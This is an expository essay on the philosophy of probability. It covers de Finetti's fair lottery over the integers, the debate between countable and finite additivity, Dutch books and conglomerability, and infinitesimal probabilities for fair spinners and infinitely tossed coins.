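De Finetti took a probability to be one person's degree of belief. He thought the rules of probability should keep her beliefs consistent but leave her free to decide which tickets, if any, to favour. Countable additivity takes away this freedom because, as with the rationals, it gives some finite group of tickets at least 99 percent of the probability. She then has to be at least 99 percent sure that the winning number is below some limit, even if she knows nothing that favours small numbers. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, quotes de Finetti's complaint that it is strange for "a formal axiom, instead of being neutral", to impose such an opinion.

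De Finetti also pointed out that ordinary probability theory allows a uniform distribution over a million tickets and over the reals between 0 and 1, so it seems odd to forbid one over the integers. Unlike the reals between 0 and 1, the integers are countable, and Kerkvliet and Meester suggest in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* that a smaller space should have a weaker requirement, with countable additivity on an uncountable set and finite additivity on a countable one. De Finetti's solution was to give every ticket probability zero and require only finite additivity.

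A common objection is that nobody could run such a lottery, because any real process for picking an integer favours the low numbers. The philosopher Jon Williamson replied in 1999 that this is a point about physical chance, not about belief. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, illustrates the difference with two coins that look the same, one of which lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other tails 90 percent of the time. Someone who picks one blindly knows the coin is biased, but should still be 50 percent confident of heads. Similarly, for every process that favours ticket 3 over ticket 8, there is another that favours 8 over 3 to the same degree.

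Bartha doesn't think this reply is conclusive. It depends on the two processes being equally likely, and anyone who rejects equal chances for the tickets can reject them for the processes too.

### Natural density and the order of the tickets

Giving every ticket probability zero doesn't determine the probability of an infinite set of tickets. The usual starting point is natural density, the limit of a set's share of the first n positive integers as n grows. The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of 7 have density 1/7. The squares, which make up only 1,000 of the first million positive integers, have density 0. Some sets have no density because their share never settles. Numbers whose first digit is 1 make up exactly 1/9 of the numbers up to 99 or 999, but about 56 percent of the numbers up to 199 or 1,999.

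Density depends on the order of the tickets. Bartha discusses an example by Norton, in which someone rearranges the tickets and prints new numbers on them:

| New number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old number | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 4 |

The pattern continues, so old tickets 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on receive all the odd new numbers. The same tickets have density 1/4 under the old numbering and 1/2 under the new one. Single tickets have probability zero under both, so the numberings conflict only on infinite sets.

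Norton responds by allowing every relabelling and giving up additivity, as he does with his infinite dartboard. Bartha instead allows only shifts of all the numbers by a fixed amount and rearrangements of finitely many tickets, and proves that these never make one set both equal to and larger than another. In his view, the numbering is part of the lottery, just as distance is part of a uniform draw from an interval.

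That is reasonable when the tickets come with numbers. But suppose we know only that one person will win out of infinitely many men and infinitely many women. If they line up alternately, the women have density 1/2, and if two women stand between each man and the next, the women have density 2/3. Nothing in the description favours either ordering, so "everyone has the same chance" does not determine the probability that the winner is a woman.

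Even with a fixed numbering, "uniform" can mean several things. Schirokauer and Kadane, in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*, compare three requirements for finitely additive probabilities:

- The probability of a set equals its natural density whenever it has one.
- Shifting a set leaves its probability unchanged.
- For every m, each possible remainder on division by m has probability 1/m.

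They prove that each requirement is strictly stronger than the next. Shift invariance gives every remainder the same chance, because the numbers with a given remainder are a shifted copy of those with any other.

A shift-invariant probability doesn't have to agree with density. For example, let the nth block be the n numbers starting at n³, so the first three blocks are {1}, {8, 9} and {27, 28, 29}. Let a set's probability be the generalised limit of the fraction of the nth block that lies in the set. Shifting the set by t changes that fraction by at most t/n, which tends to zero, so the probability is shift-invariant. But the union of the blocks has probability 1, even though it has density zero and contains only about half a percent of the first million numbers.

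Requiring every remainder to be equally likely is a weaker condition still. The nth member of the list 2, 4, 9, 28, 125, ... is n! + n. Once n reaches m, n! is a multiple of m, so the nth member has the same remainder as n when divided by m, and all the remainders come up equally often in the long run. We can define a set's probability as the generalised limit of its share of the first n members of this list. The list then has probability 1, but adding 1 to every member gives a set with probability 0.

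Kerkvliet and Meester want a requirement stronger than agreement with density, so that more sets have a definite probability. Their requirement about copying one set into another leads to a rule that weights each number n by 1/n. A set's probability is the limit of its share of the total weight over longer and longer stretches, provided that this share converges at the same rate wherever the stretches begin. The numbers whose first digit is 1 have probability of about 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, because on a logarithmic scale the range from 100 to 200 fills that fraction of the range from 100 to 1,000.

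They prove that all probabilities meeting their conditions assign the same value to each set this rule covers, and that no larger collection of sets has this property. If one accepts the conditions and the order of the tickets, the rule therefore gives a natural answer to many more questions than density alone.

### Selling every ticket

The standard case for countable additivity is a betting argument. Suppose a person's probability for a ticket is the price at which she would buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if that ticket wins. If every ticket has probability zero, she'll sell each contract for nothing. Someone who collects all the contracts pays her nothing, and she owes him $1 whichever ticket wins. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if she would accept each one but is certain to lose money on them together.

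De Finetti himself had used Dutch books to justify finite additivity, and he knew that his lottery was open to one. According to Howson, he replied that only finite sets of bets should count. Someone who gives away a billion contracts can still avoid a loss, because one of the other tickets may win.

The argument is restricted to finitely many bets because it assumes that a combination of acceptable bets is itself acceptable. De Finetti thought this was only roughly true even for a few bets, because people dislike risk. The Dutch books for the finite rules need at most three bets, which can be small, so the approximation does little harm. Extending the assumption to infinitely many bets, he said, begs the question. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) explains the limit by the fact that a person can check a commitment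 to finitely many bets.

Williamson defended the betting argument for countable additivity. He allowed infinitely many bets at exactly fair prices, as long as the total paid for them is finite. If a bettor's prices for the tickets add up to less than 1, an opponent can buy every ticket from her and guarantee her a loss. If they add up to exactly 1, no set of bets guarantees a loss.

Easwaran points out in *Why Countable Additivity?* that this argument proves more than Williamson wanted, because it doesn't require the tickets to be countable. In a uniform draw from the interval between 0 and 1, each point has a fair price of zero, and a person who sells a $1 contract on every point at that price is also certain to lose $1. So if the argument rules out the fair lottery, it also rules out the uniform distribution on an interval.

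Easwaran repairs the argument with an idea from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. He assumes only that she accepts bets at prices better than fair, so the buyer must add a bonus to each sale. For the integers, the buyer can pay 1/3 of a dollar for the contract on ticket 1, 1/9 for ticket 2, 1/27 for ticket 3 and so on. These payments total 50 cents and she still owes $1, so she is certain to lose 50 cents. This fails for the points of an interval because uncountably many positive bonuses add up to infinity, so this version supports countable additivity but nothing stronger.

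Easwaran therefore answers the charge that countable additivity stops at an arbitrary place, but not de Finetti's objection that a person can accept each bet in an infinite collection without accepting all of them together. After selling any finite number of the bets, she has made money and has probability zero of owing anything. Only the complete collection guarantees a loss, and the claim that the collection's value is the sum of the individual bets' values is close to countable additivity itself.

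### A lottery that seems better for every ticket

In his other argument, which doesn't involve betting, Easwaran compares the fair lottery with one in which the winning number is the number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads. Ticket n wins this lottery with probability 1/2ⁿ, so every ticket is more likely to win than in the fair lottery. Every ticket holder would therefore prefer the coin lottery, although both lotteries have exactly one winner. Easwaran thinks this is absurd, because a change that helps some ticket holders must hurt others.

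The same comparison works against any finitely additive probability whose values for the individual tickets add up to less than 1. We can give half of the missing probability to ticket 1, a quarter to ticket 2, an eighth to ticket 3 and so on, which makes every ticket more likely to win. The comparison doesn't work against a uniform draw from an interval, because no probability can give every one of the interval's uncountably many points a value above zero.

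But a group of ticket holders can lose even when each member gains. The holders of all the tickets above 20 include the winner with probability 1 in the fair lottery, but with probability less than one in a million in the coin lottery. Easwaran regards such cases as a further oddity of the fair lottery. Someone who accepts the fair lottery can answer that ticket-by-ticket comparisons are misleading, because the chances of an infinite group's members don't determine the chance of the group. The principle that not every ticket can gain is very plausible for finite lotteries, and the disagreement is over whether to extend it to infinite ones.

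### Bartha's prices for pairs of tickets

Bartha accepts the betting argument but still thinks the tickets can be equally likely. He proposes that a person has no price for a contract on a single ticket. Any positive price is too high, because she would have to charge the same for every ticket, and zero is too low, because the buyer might win.

She can still compare two tickets. Suppose a contract pays her $1 if ticket 3 wins, costs her $1 if ticket 8 wins, and pays nothing otherwise. If she regards the contract as fair with no upfront payment, she considers the two tickets equally likely. Bartha shows that avoiding Dutch books makes such comparisons finitely additive. They don't violate countable additivity, because that axiom applies to probabilities and the individual tickets have none. The event that an even-numbered ticket wins can still have probability 1/2.

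This approach assumes only what de Finetti's intuition supports, that the tickets have equal chances, and not that those chances are zero. But a person then can't say how likely ticket 7 is to win, so they can't use the ordinary formula for conditional probability to learn from the fact that it won. Zero probabilities cause the most trouble in this same kind of learning.

### Dubins's example

The mathematician Lester Dubins combined the fair lottery with an ordinary one. We toss a fair coin and keep the result hidden. If it lands heads, we draw a number with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If it lands tails, we draw it from the fair lottery. We then announce the number.

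Suppose the number is 7. The probability of heads followed by a 7 is 1/2 × 1/128 = 1/256. The probability of tails followed by a 7 is 1/2 × 0 = 0. The total probability of a 7 is therefore 1/256, and

P(tails given 7) = 0 ÷ 1/256 = 0.

The same calculation works for every other number, so the probability that we used the fair lottery always falls from 1/2 before the announcement to 0 after it. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld call this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion". Half the time the coin lands tails, and the announcement then makes a careful person certain, wrongly, that we didn't use the fair lottery.

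In a finite version of the problem, where tails means a uniform draw from 1 to N, small numbers are evidence for heads and large numbers for tails.

| N | Probability of tails after a 7 | Smallest number that favours tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013% | 20 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000013% | 30 |

With a thousand tickets, more than 99 percent of tails flips produce a number of at least 10, so the evidence usually favours the correct result. As N grows, a number must be larger to favour tails, but a tails flip still almost always produces one that does. In the infinite lottery, no number favours tails, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

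De Finetti accepted the result. He wrote that such surprises "are called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He also suggested choosing a cutoff, then betting on heads if the number is no larger than the cutoff and on tails if it is larger. With a cutoff of 10, this strategy is right with probability 2,047/2,048, because a number drawn in a fair lottery exceeds the cutoff with probability 1. Someone who follows her updated probabilities always bets on heads and is right only half the time.

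The betting rule is good advice before the draw, but it conflicts with her beliefs afterward. If the number is 5,000, the rule requires her to bet on tails, which she now gives probability zero. Also, no cutoff is best, since raising it always improves the chance of being right.

### Conglomerability

In Dubins's example, the probability of tails is 1/2 overall but 0 given any particular number. This violates conglomerability, which requires an event's overall probability to lie within the range of its probabilities given each cell of a partition. A partition divides the possible outcomes into cells that don't overlap, here "the number is 1", "the number is 2" and so on.

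Countable additivity prevents this for every countable partition. Under it, the overall probability is an average of the probabilities given each cell, weighted by the cells' probabilities, which add up to 1. In Dubins's example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. The other half of the probability isn't assigned to any particular number, so the average leaves it out.

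Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 1984 that the problem is general. As Howson reports their theorem, under certain broad conditions every merely finitely additive probability that takes infinitely many values fails conglomerability for some countable partition. So refusing to mix the fair lottery with another draw does not avoid the difficulty.

We can see this in the fair lottery alone if we also assume that any three tickets are equally likely to win, given that one of them does. Suppose we divide the tickets into the groups 1, 2, 4; 3, 6, 8; 5, 10, 12; and so on, each with one odd number and two even ones. Given any of these groups, the probability of an even winner is 2/3. We can also divide them into the groups 2, 1, 3; 4, 5, 7; 6, 9, 11; and so on, each with one even number and two odd ones. Given any of these, the probability of an even winner is 1/3. The overall probability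 of an even winner can't equal both 2/3 and 1/3, so for at least one of the two partitions it differs from the probability given each group.

Countable additivity doesn't guarantee conglomerability for every partition, though. Howson also reports a result of Schervish and his colleagues that every probability which allows uncountable partitions fails to be conglomerable for at least one partition. De Finetti could therefore say that his opponents face the same kind of surprise. But their failures arise only in partitions with uncountably many cells, while his can arise when someone announces a whole number.

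### Paying to avoid free information

These failures affect decisions. Suppose that, in Dubins's example, a person who updates her beliefs in the usual way can take a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $1 if it landed heads. Before the announcement, the bet's expected value is 50 cents. After the announcement, whatever the number, she will refuse the bet and get nothing. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 50 cents to decide before hearing the number rather than after.

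With countably additive beliefs, free information about a countable set of possibilities never has a negative value in this sense. Whatever she learns, she will then expect her new choice to be at least as good as the one she would have made before, and her current expectation is the average of these later expectations. In Dubins's example, this average again omits half the probability.

An opponent can also take money from her with only two transactions. Before the announcement, she pays 49 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, because she values it at 50 cents. Afterwards she thinks the contract is worthless and sells it back for 1 cent. She has lost 48 cents, and she could have foreseen the loss.

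De Finetti's restriction to finite sets of bets doesn't give the same protection here as it did against the sale of every ticket, because she makes only two trades. He could still answer that her loss is certain only given her plans for infinitely many possible announcements, and that a consistent person needn't be able to combine all those plans into one. That answer is harder to accept, because she'll have to follow one of the plans as soon as she hears the number.

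### Two players who are both certain

Suppose two players draw numbers from separate fair lotteries over the positive integers, and each sees only their own number. If one player draws 5,000, only 5,000 numbers are no larger. Each of those numbers has probability zero, so by finite additivity the other player's number is larger with probability 1. The same reasoning applies to the other player, whatever number they draw. Each player therefore assigns probability 1 to the other having the larger number, and at least one of them must be wrong.

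Before the players look at their numbers, each seems equally likely, by symmetry, to have the larger one. But they can foresee that after looking, each will be nearly certain that the other's number is larger. A bookmaker could then sell each player, for $99, a contract that pays $100 if the other player's number is larger. The bookmaker collects $198 and pays out at most $100.

This argument has the same structure as Freiling's argument about darts, with finitely many smaller numbers in place of countably many earlier points. The standard reply to Freiling is that the event "y comes before x" has no probability. In the lottery, every set of pairs can have a finitely additive probability, but the two separate lotteries don't determine the probability that the second player's number is larger. Averaging over the first player's number gives 1, and averaging over the second player's number gives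 0. Finite additivity permits either answer, as well as 1/2.

For Howson, the fact that the winner is certain to exceed any number one names is a reason not to regret losing the lottery.

### Howson's weaker rule

Howson regards Dubins's result as a real inconsistency, not just a surprise. In *Beyond finite additivity*, published after his death, he traces it to a failure of deduction. If we are certain of some premises, we should be certain of whatever follows from them. Finite additivity guarantees this for any finite number of premises, but not for infinitely many. In the fair lottery, "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on each have probability 1, but together they imply that every ticket loses, which has probability 0.

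He therefore proposes a rule, which he calls C-minus, that if each event in a countable list has probability 1, then so does the event that they all happen. This immediately rules out the fair lottery. It also rules out Dubins's probabilities, under which "If the number is 7, the coin landed heads" has probability 1, as does the corresponding statement for every other number. Since some number comes up, these statements together imply that the coin landed heads. By C-minus, heads then has probability 1, but the coin is assumed to be fair.

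The rule must be limited to countable lists, because in a uniform draw from an interval, "the result is not x" has probability 1 for every x, yet these statements can't all be true. Howson defends the restriction by pointing out that actual measurements only place a quantity within an interval, and that an interval can be divided into at most countably many shorter ones.

In 2014 Howson had instead favoured keeping the fair lottery and rejecting conditionalisation, the rule that a person's new probability for an event should be her old probability for it given what she has learned. He now calls rejecting the rule "a strategy of despair", because Bayesian accounts of learning from experience depend on it.

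C-minus is weaker than countable additivity and doesn't prevent all of the trouble. We can see this in Dubins's example by ignoring the coin and considering only the number. The fair lottery here gives each set a probability equal to its density, if it has one. Number n has total probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is positive, so only the empty set has probability zero and these probabilities satisfy C-minus. An odd number has probability 2/3 in the ordinary draw and 1/2 in the fair lottery, so its overall probability is 7/12. But if we learn which of the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on contains the number, the probability of an odd number becomes 2/3 whichever pair it is, because the odd number in each pair is twice as likely as the even one.

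Someone with these beliefs values a contract that pays $1 if the number is odd at just over 58 cents, so she will sell it for 59 cents. Once she learns the pair, she will buy it back for 66 cents, which guarantees her a loss of 7 cents. C-minus prevents foreseeable jumps from 1/2 to certainty, but not smaller foreseeable changes. Anyone who thinks Dubins's example shows a real inconsistency has a similar reason to object here, and full countable additivity removes both problems.

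Howson leaves open whether to adopt the full axiom of countable additivity. He doesn't think we should reject a probability that violates conglomerability merely because the violation seems counterintuitive. In favor of the axiom, he mentions the betting argument, the many theorems that need it, and its success in physics.

### Learning general laws

The choice of axiom also matters for scientific hypotheses. Suppose a light either flashes or stays dark each day, and we want to know whether it will stay dark forever. We give this hypothesis probability 1/2. If it is false, the first flash comes on day n with probability 1/2ⁿ. After ten dark days, the probability that the light stays dark forever is

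1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1,024), or about 99.9 percent.

With any other countably additive distribution over the day of the first flash, we also become ever more confident that the light will never flash as the dark days continue, though perhaps more slowly. If we choose the day by a fair lottery instead, even a billion dark days have probability 1 whether the light will flash eventually or never, so the probability that it will never flash stays at 1/2.

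The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that this confidence comes from the axiom rather than the evidence. The axiom forces us to believe that if a general law is false, we'll probably find a counterexample within some finite period rather than at any later time. Bartha replies that the symmetry of the lottery doesn't carry over to such cases. In the lottery, we know that exactly one ticket wins, and nothing distinguishes one ticket from another. But "the first flash comes on day 100" implies 99 dark days before it, while "the first flash comes on day 2" implies only one, and we don't know that there will be a flash at all. Giving up countable additivity for the lottery therefore doesn't commit anyone to giving it up in science.

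### Beliefs that no finite observation can separate

Kolmogorov doubted that countable additivity has a clear empirical meaning, and wrote that "it is almost impossible to elucidate" one. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) connects this doubt with a puzzling remark in the *Grundbegriffe* that an event with probability zero in a single trial may still happen in a long enough series of trials. Under countable additivity, the probability that the event ever happens is zero, even in an endless series.

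Vovk proves that the remark is consistent with Kolmogorov's first five axioms. For example, the event could happen exactly once, on a trial chosen by a fair lottery. The probability that it happens is then zero on each trial and zero within the first billion trials, but it happens at some point with probability 1. For any number of trials fixed in advance, the predictions are the same as for a process in which the event never happens.

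Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, construct beliefs that carry this further. In terms of the light, a person's probability is divided as follows:

- With probability 1/4, a fair coin decides each day whether the light flashes.
- With probability 1/4, it flashes exactly once, on day n with probability 1/2ⁿ.
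- With probability 1/2, it flashes exactly once, on a day drawn from a lottery that gives every single day probability zero.

These beliefs aren't countably additive. The probabilities of "only on day 1", "only on day 2" and so on add up to 1/4, but the probability of exactly one flash is 3/4. Suppose a second person replaces the last possibility with "it never flashes" and keeps the others, which makes her beliefs countably additive. Both people assign the same probability to every event that can be settled in a fixed number of days, because within those days a flash beyond every fixed day looks the same as no flash at all.

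After ten dark days, the first person is about 99.95 percent sure that the light will flash exactly once. The second is about 99.9 percent sure that it will never flash. Khan and colleagues also prove that the first person assigns probability 1 to her beliefs about any event converging to the truth, so a person doesn't need countable additivity to expect such convergence. The two people will accept the same bets on what happens by any given date, so those bets can't show which of them has the better rule for infinite collections of events.

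## A fair spinner and infinitesimal probabilities

De Finetti's lottery gives every ticket zero chance of winning, even though some ticket has to win. Some philosophers object that only impossible events should have probability zero. The same objection applies to the uniform distribution on a circle, which is countably additive. One response is to allow probabilities that are infinitely small but above zero.

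### The spinner and the case for regularity

The standard example is a fair spinner. Bottazzi and Katz quote the philosopher Martin Barrett's description of a perfectly sharp, nearly frictionless pointer that turns on a disk and stops at a random point on the edge. We label the points with the real numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. Barrett requires that the chance of stopping in any set of points does not depend on where the pointer starts, and that turning the scale by any angle does not change the chances. Lebesgue measure meets these requirements, but it gives every point probability zero.

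That violates regularity, the requirement that every possible outcome have a probability above zero. In *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, the philosopher Matthew Parker argues against this requirement but explains why people want it. A possible event seems like it should be more likely than an impossible one, and someone who gives an event probability zero can never raise that probability by ordinary updating. She should even accept a bet in which she loses something if the event happens and gains nothing if it doesn't.

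Real-valued probabilities can't be both fair and regular on an infinite set, because any n points with the same positive chance p have a total chance above 1 once n is larger than 1/p. This argument uses only finite additivity, so giving up countable additivity doesn't help. But non-Archimedean number systems have positive numbers p so small that no whole number is larger than 1/p.

### Infinitesimals and hyperreal numbers

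The hyperreal numbers extend the reals with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every fraction 1/n, and with infinite numbers, such as the reciprocals of infinitesimals. The logician Abraham Robinson made the hyperreals rigorous in the 1960s.

We can build the hyperreals from infinite sequences of reals, using the large and small sets of whole numbers that defined generalised limits. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a large set of places, and we add and multiply sequences term by term. The real number 5 is the sequence 5, 5, 5 and so on. The sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on exceeds any given real at all but finitely many places, so it represents an infinite number, which we call α. Its reciprocal 1/α is the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is positive everywhere but eventually falls below any positive real.

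Every finite hyperreal is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part. For example, the standard part of 1/2 + 1/α is 1/2.

### The infinite lottery with infinitesimal chances

Benci and colleagues apply this to the lottery over the positive integers. For any set of tickets, they calculate the fraction of the first n tickets that belong to the set, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The set's chance of containing the winning ticket is the hyperreal that this sequence of fractions represents. For ticket 3, the fractions are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. These match the sequence for 1/α from the third term on, so ticket 3 has chance 1/α, and so does every other ticket. Every set of tickets has a chance, and only the empty set has chance zero.

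A different rule for infinite sums replaces countable additivity. To find the chance that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens, we add their shares of the first n tickets for each n and take the hyperreal that the sequence of totals represents. For the individual tickets, the total is n × 1/n = 1 for every n, so the chances of all the tickets add up to 1. The usual method would add the chances 1/α one at a time, but the sum would still be infinitesimal after any finite number of tickets.

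Under the new rule, the sum over the even tickets is about 1/2, although its terms are also 1/α, 1/α, 1/α and so on. The sum therefore depends on which tickets we include as well as on the list of terms, which is how the theory avoids the contradiction Chalmers derived from infinitesimal chances.

Infinitesimal probabilities can also differ between sets with the same natural density. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* (2025) describes a lottery, devised by Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong, in which God picks a positive integer and the winner receives eternal salvation. Players can choose between tickets 1 to 100 and tickets 101 to 1,000,000. Both sets have density zero, but their infinitesimal chances are 100/α and 999,900/α, so the second set is the better choice.

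Some of the exact values depend on an arbitrary choice. The first n tickets include n/2 even ones if n is even and (n − 1)/2 if n is odd. The chance of drawing an even ticket is therefore 1/2 if the even places form a large set, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if they don't. Benci and colleagues show that we can avoid this by using only the stages where the number of tickets is a factorial (1, 2, 6, 24 and so on). The chance of drawing a multiple of k is then exactly 1/k for any k.

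If we replace every chance by its standard part, we get back a probability that is only finitely additive. De Finetti knew about infinitesimals but, as Benci and colleagues report, rejected them as "a useless complication of language". Infinitesimals do little to help with Dubins's example. After a 7 is announced, the probability of tails is about 128/α instead of zero, but the person who paid 49 cents for a contract on tails will still sell it back for 1 cent.

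### Rotating by an irrational angle

We can use finite stages for the spinner too. For each stage, we start with a finite set of points on the circle and add every point we can reach from them by rotating through multiples of 1/m! of a turn. The chance of any set is then the fraction of these points it contains. Once m is at least 3, rotating by a third of a turn only rearranges the points, so a set has the same chance after that rotation. If we combine larger and larger stages into a hyperreal probability, every point has the same infinitesimal chance, and rotating any set by a rational fraction of a turn leaves its chance unchanged. Bottazzi and Katz add that we can make the chance of every Lebesgue-measurable set infinitely close to its Lebesgue measure.

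This doesn't work for irrational rotations. Suppose we start at 0 and keep rotating by √2 − 1, or about 0.414 of a turn. The positions are

0, 0.414, 0.828, 0.243, 0.657, ...

No position repeats, because if two were the same, some whole number of these rotations would add up to a whole number of turns, and √2 − 1 would be rational.

Let A be the set of all these positions. If we rotate A once more by the same angle, each position moves to the next one. The rotated set, A′, therefore contains everything in A except the starting point 0. Invariance under all rotations requires A and A′ to have the same chance. But by finite additivity,

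P(A) = P(A′) + P(0).

So the point 0 must have chance zero, which contradicts regularity.

Lebesgue measure avoids the contradiction because A is countable, so A and A′ both have probability zero. The argument doesn't depend on probabilities being real numbers, so using a larger number system can't avoid the contradiction. Restricting the axiom of choice doesn't help either, because we have described A explicitly.

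Pruss proves that a regular hyperreal probability can respect every symmetry in a set if and only if applying any finitely many of them to a point, repeatedly and in any order, always leads to only finitely many points. Rational rotations meet this condition because any finite collection of them has a common denominator, but even a single irrational rotation does not.

### Williamson's coin

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson made a related argument about a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let p be the chance that every toss lands heads, and q the chance that every toss after the first does. The first toss is independent of the others, so p = q/2. But the tosses after the first also form an endless series, which differs from the full series only in starting a second later, so Williamson argues that p = q. Then p = p/2, so p is zero even if we allow infinitesimals.

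Williamson's critics reject the step p = q. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, denies that the two events have the same structure. In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, he concludes that the argument refutes an assumption about shifting a series of tosses, not regularity. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) accepts that starting one toss later doubles the chance of all heads, and adds that tossing twice as often squares it. Both claims fit a chance of (1/2)^N, where N is an infinite number of tosses. One toss fewer gives (1/2)^(N − 1), and twice as many gives (1/2)^(2N).

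So a consistent theory can reject p = q, but the result is still odd. If two people toss similar coins forever and one starts a second later, the later starter would have twice the chance of getting only heads, even though the coins and tosses don't differ.

### Parker's dartboard

Parker makes the same kind of objection without an endless process. He takes a line from the centre of a dartboard to its edge, along with every line reached by repeatedly rotating it by one radian. A full turn is 2π radians, an irrational number, so no two of these spokes coincide. Rotating the whole set by one more radian removes only the first spoke. Under regularity, a dart is therefore more likely to land on the original set than on the rotated one, however badly someone throws it. Parker finds it physically implausible that the dart's chances could depend on so small a difference.

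A defender of regularity can reply that the rotated set should be less likely than the original because it is only part of it. Parker answers that the problem also arises for sets that don't overlap. For example, let B be the set A rotated by half a turn. B has no points in common with A, because no number of irrational steps adds up to half a turn. We can also get B by rotating A′ through a different angle. If neither rotation changed the chances, A and A′ would both be as likely as B, and so as likely as each other, which regularity forbids. So at least one of these rotations changes a set's chance, even though B overlaps neither A nor A′.

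This shows that regular chances can't come from physical laws that treat all directions alike. The argument doesn't reveal an experimentally detectable error, since A can have an infinitesimal chance and the chances of A and A′ differ only by the chance of a single point. Hoek also accepted an undetectable bias, but only for non-measurable sets, whereas regularity requires one even for a set as simple as A.

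### Which infinitesimal?

Pruss has two other objections. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) reports his claim that there is no rational reason to choose one infinitesimal value over another. For example, we can split every probability in the lottery over the integers into its standard part and an infinitesimal remainder, then double the remainder. Each ticket's probability changes from 1/α to 2/α, but the whole lottery still has probability 1. The new probabilities are finitely additive and regular, and they rank any two bets with finitely many real payoffs the same way as before.

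Bottazzi and Katz reply in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020) that the rescaled chances violate Robinson's transfer principle, which carries facts about ordinary numbers over to the hyperreals. Since each of n equally likely tickets has chance 1/n, each of α equally likely tickets must have chance 1/α. If each had chance 2/α instead, the rule for infinite sums would give a total of 2.

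This is a good answer to the rescaling, because the rescaled chances break the rule that replaced countable additivity. But it leaves open whether the chance of an even ticket is 1/2 or slightly less, since both values satisfy the transfer principle. Bottazzi and Katz point out that the chances are unique once we have chosen the infinite set of points to count, but we still have to choose that set.

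In their 2025 paper, they argue that the real-valued approach has the same problem. More than one real-valued model is rotation-invariant, gives equal chances to equal lengths and assigns a probability to every point, because Lebesgue measure has more than one rotation-invariant extension. We can get a unique model by assigning probabilities only to finite unions of intervals. But that model has a regular infinitesimal counterpart, in which any two intervals of the same length have exactly the same chance if both include their left endpoint and exclude their right one.

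So a lack of uniqueness isn't enough to rule out infinitesimals. But infinitesimal models can disagree about sets as simple as the even tickets, although only by an infinitesimal amount, whereas all extensions of Lebesgue measure agree on every set that has a Lebesgue measure, including A.

### Is the model built into the description?

Bottazzi and Katz also accuse the critics of building their preferred model into their description of the process. Williamson, for example, describes endless tosses one second apart, which already labels them with the positive integers. We could instead represent a vast number of tosses by an infinite hyperreal whole number N. Leaving out the first toss then gives a shorter series of N − 1 tosses, so there is no reason to expect the same chance of all heads. Similarly, we could give a spinner N evenly spaced stopping points, so that rotating it one step at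 a time returns it to its starting position after N steps.

This reply is reasonable if the spinner is meant to represent a physical device, since nobody knows whether any physical process has infinitely many steps. It is less helpful if we want a random real number, because Barrett's pointer can stop at any real point on the circle, and rotating the circle by an irrational angle is as much a symmetry as rotating it by half a turn. Bottazzi and Katz prove that none of their models with N points is invariant under all real rotations, and they propose requiring invariance only under rational ones.

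Pruss also objects that such restrictions seem ad hoc. With infinitesimals, we can require that swapping heads and tails on any chosen tosses leave the chances unchanged, because doing the same swap twice restores the original results. But if the series of tosses has no beginning or end, we can't also require that moving every result one place along leave the chances unchanged. The two symmetries seem equally natural, and the standard theory keeps both. This seems to me the strongest case against infinitesimals, because it doesn't depend on any one choice of model.

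Taking conditional probabilities as basic, as Pruss did for shifts of the line, also preserves invariance under all rotations of the circle. If we learn that the pointer stopped at either 0 or 0.414, for example, each has probability 1/2. This achieves one of the main aims of regularity. But given that the pointer stopped somewhere in A, the probability that it stopped at 0 is still zero.

### Infinitesimal chances on the whole line

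Infinitesimals also give something close to a uniform draw from the whole real line. Benci and colleagues use finite sets of points that run from −n to n, spaced 1/n apart, with the same pattern of extra irrational points in every gap. As before, n runs through the factorials, and the probability of a set of reals comes from the share of these points that lie in it. Every real number then has the same positive infinitesimal chance. The interval from 0 to 1,000 is exactly a thousand times as likely as the interval from 0 to 1, whereas a real-valued, finitely additive, shift-invariant probability gives both intervals probability zero.

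The chances of intervals with irrational lengths can't be exactly proportional to length. If they were, a number known to lie between 0 and √2 would have a 1/√2 chance of being below 1. But at every finite stage the actual chance is a ratio of two whole numbers, so it never equals 1/√2, and the resulting hyperreal is infinitely close to 1/√2 but not equal to it.

Shift invariance fails more seriously on the line than on the circle. Shifting the half-line [0, ∞) up by 1 removes the interval [0, 1), which has a positive chance. Any other shift also changes the half-line's chance, so no shift preserves the chance of every set. Rational rotations of the circle can preserve every set's chance because repeating one eventually returns every point to its starting place, which never happens with shifts along the line. In the model of Benci and colleagues, a bounded set still keeps its exact chance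 when we shift it by a rational distance.

The choice of finite stages can also change probabilities by more than an infinitesimal here. The chance of a positive number is infinitely close to 1/2 if the stages run from −n to n, and to 2/3 if they run from −n to 2n, much as with ordinary uniform draws from longer and longer intervals. In both cases, every real number has the same chance of being picked.

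## A flat prior for an unknown quantity

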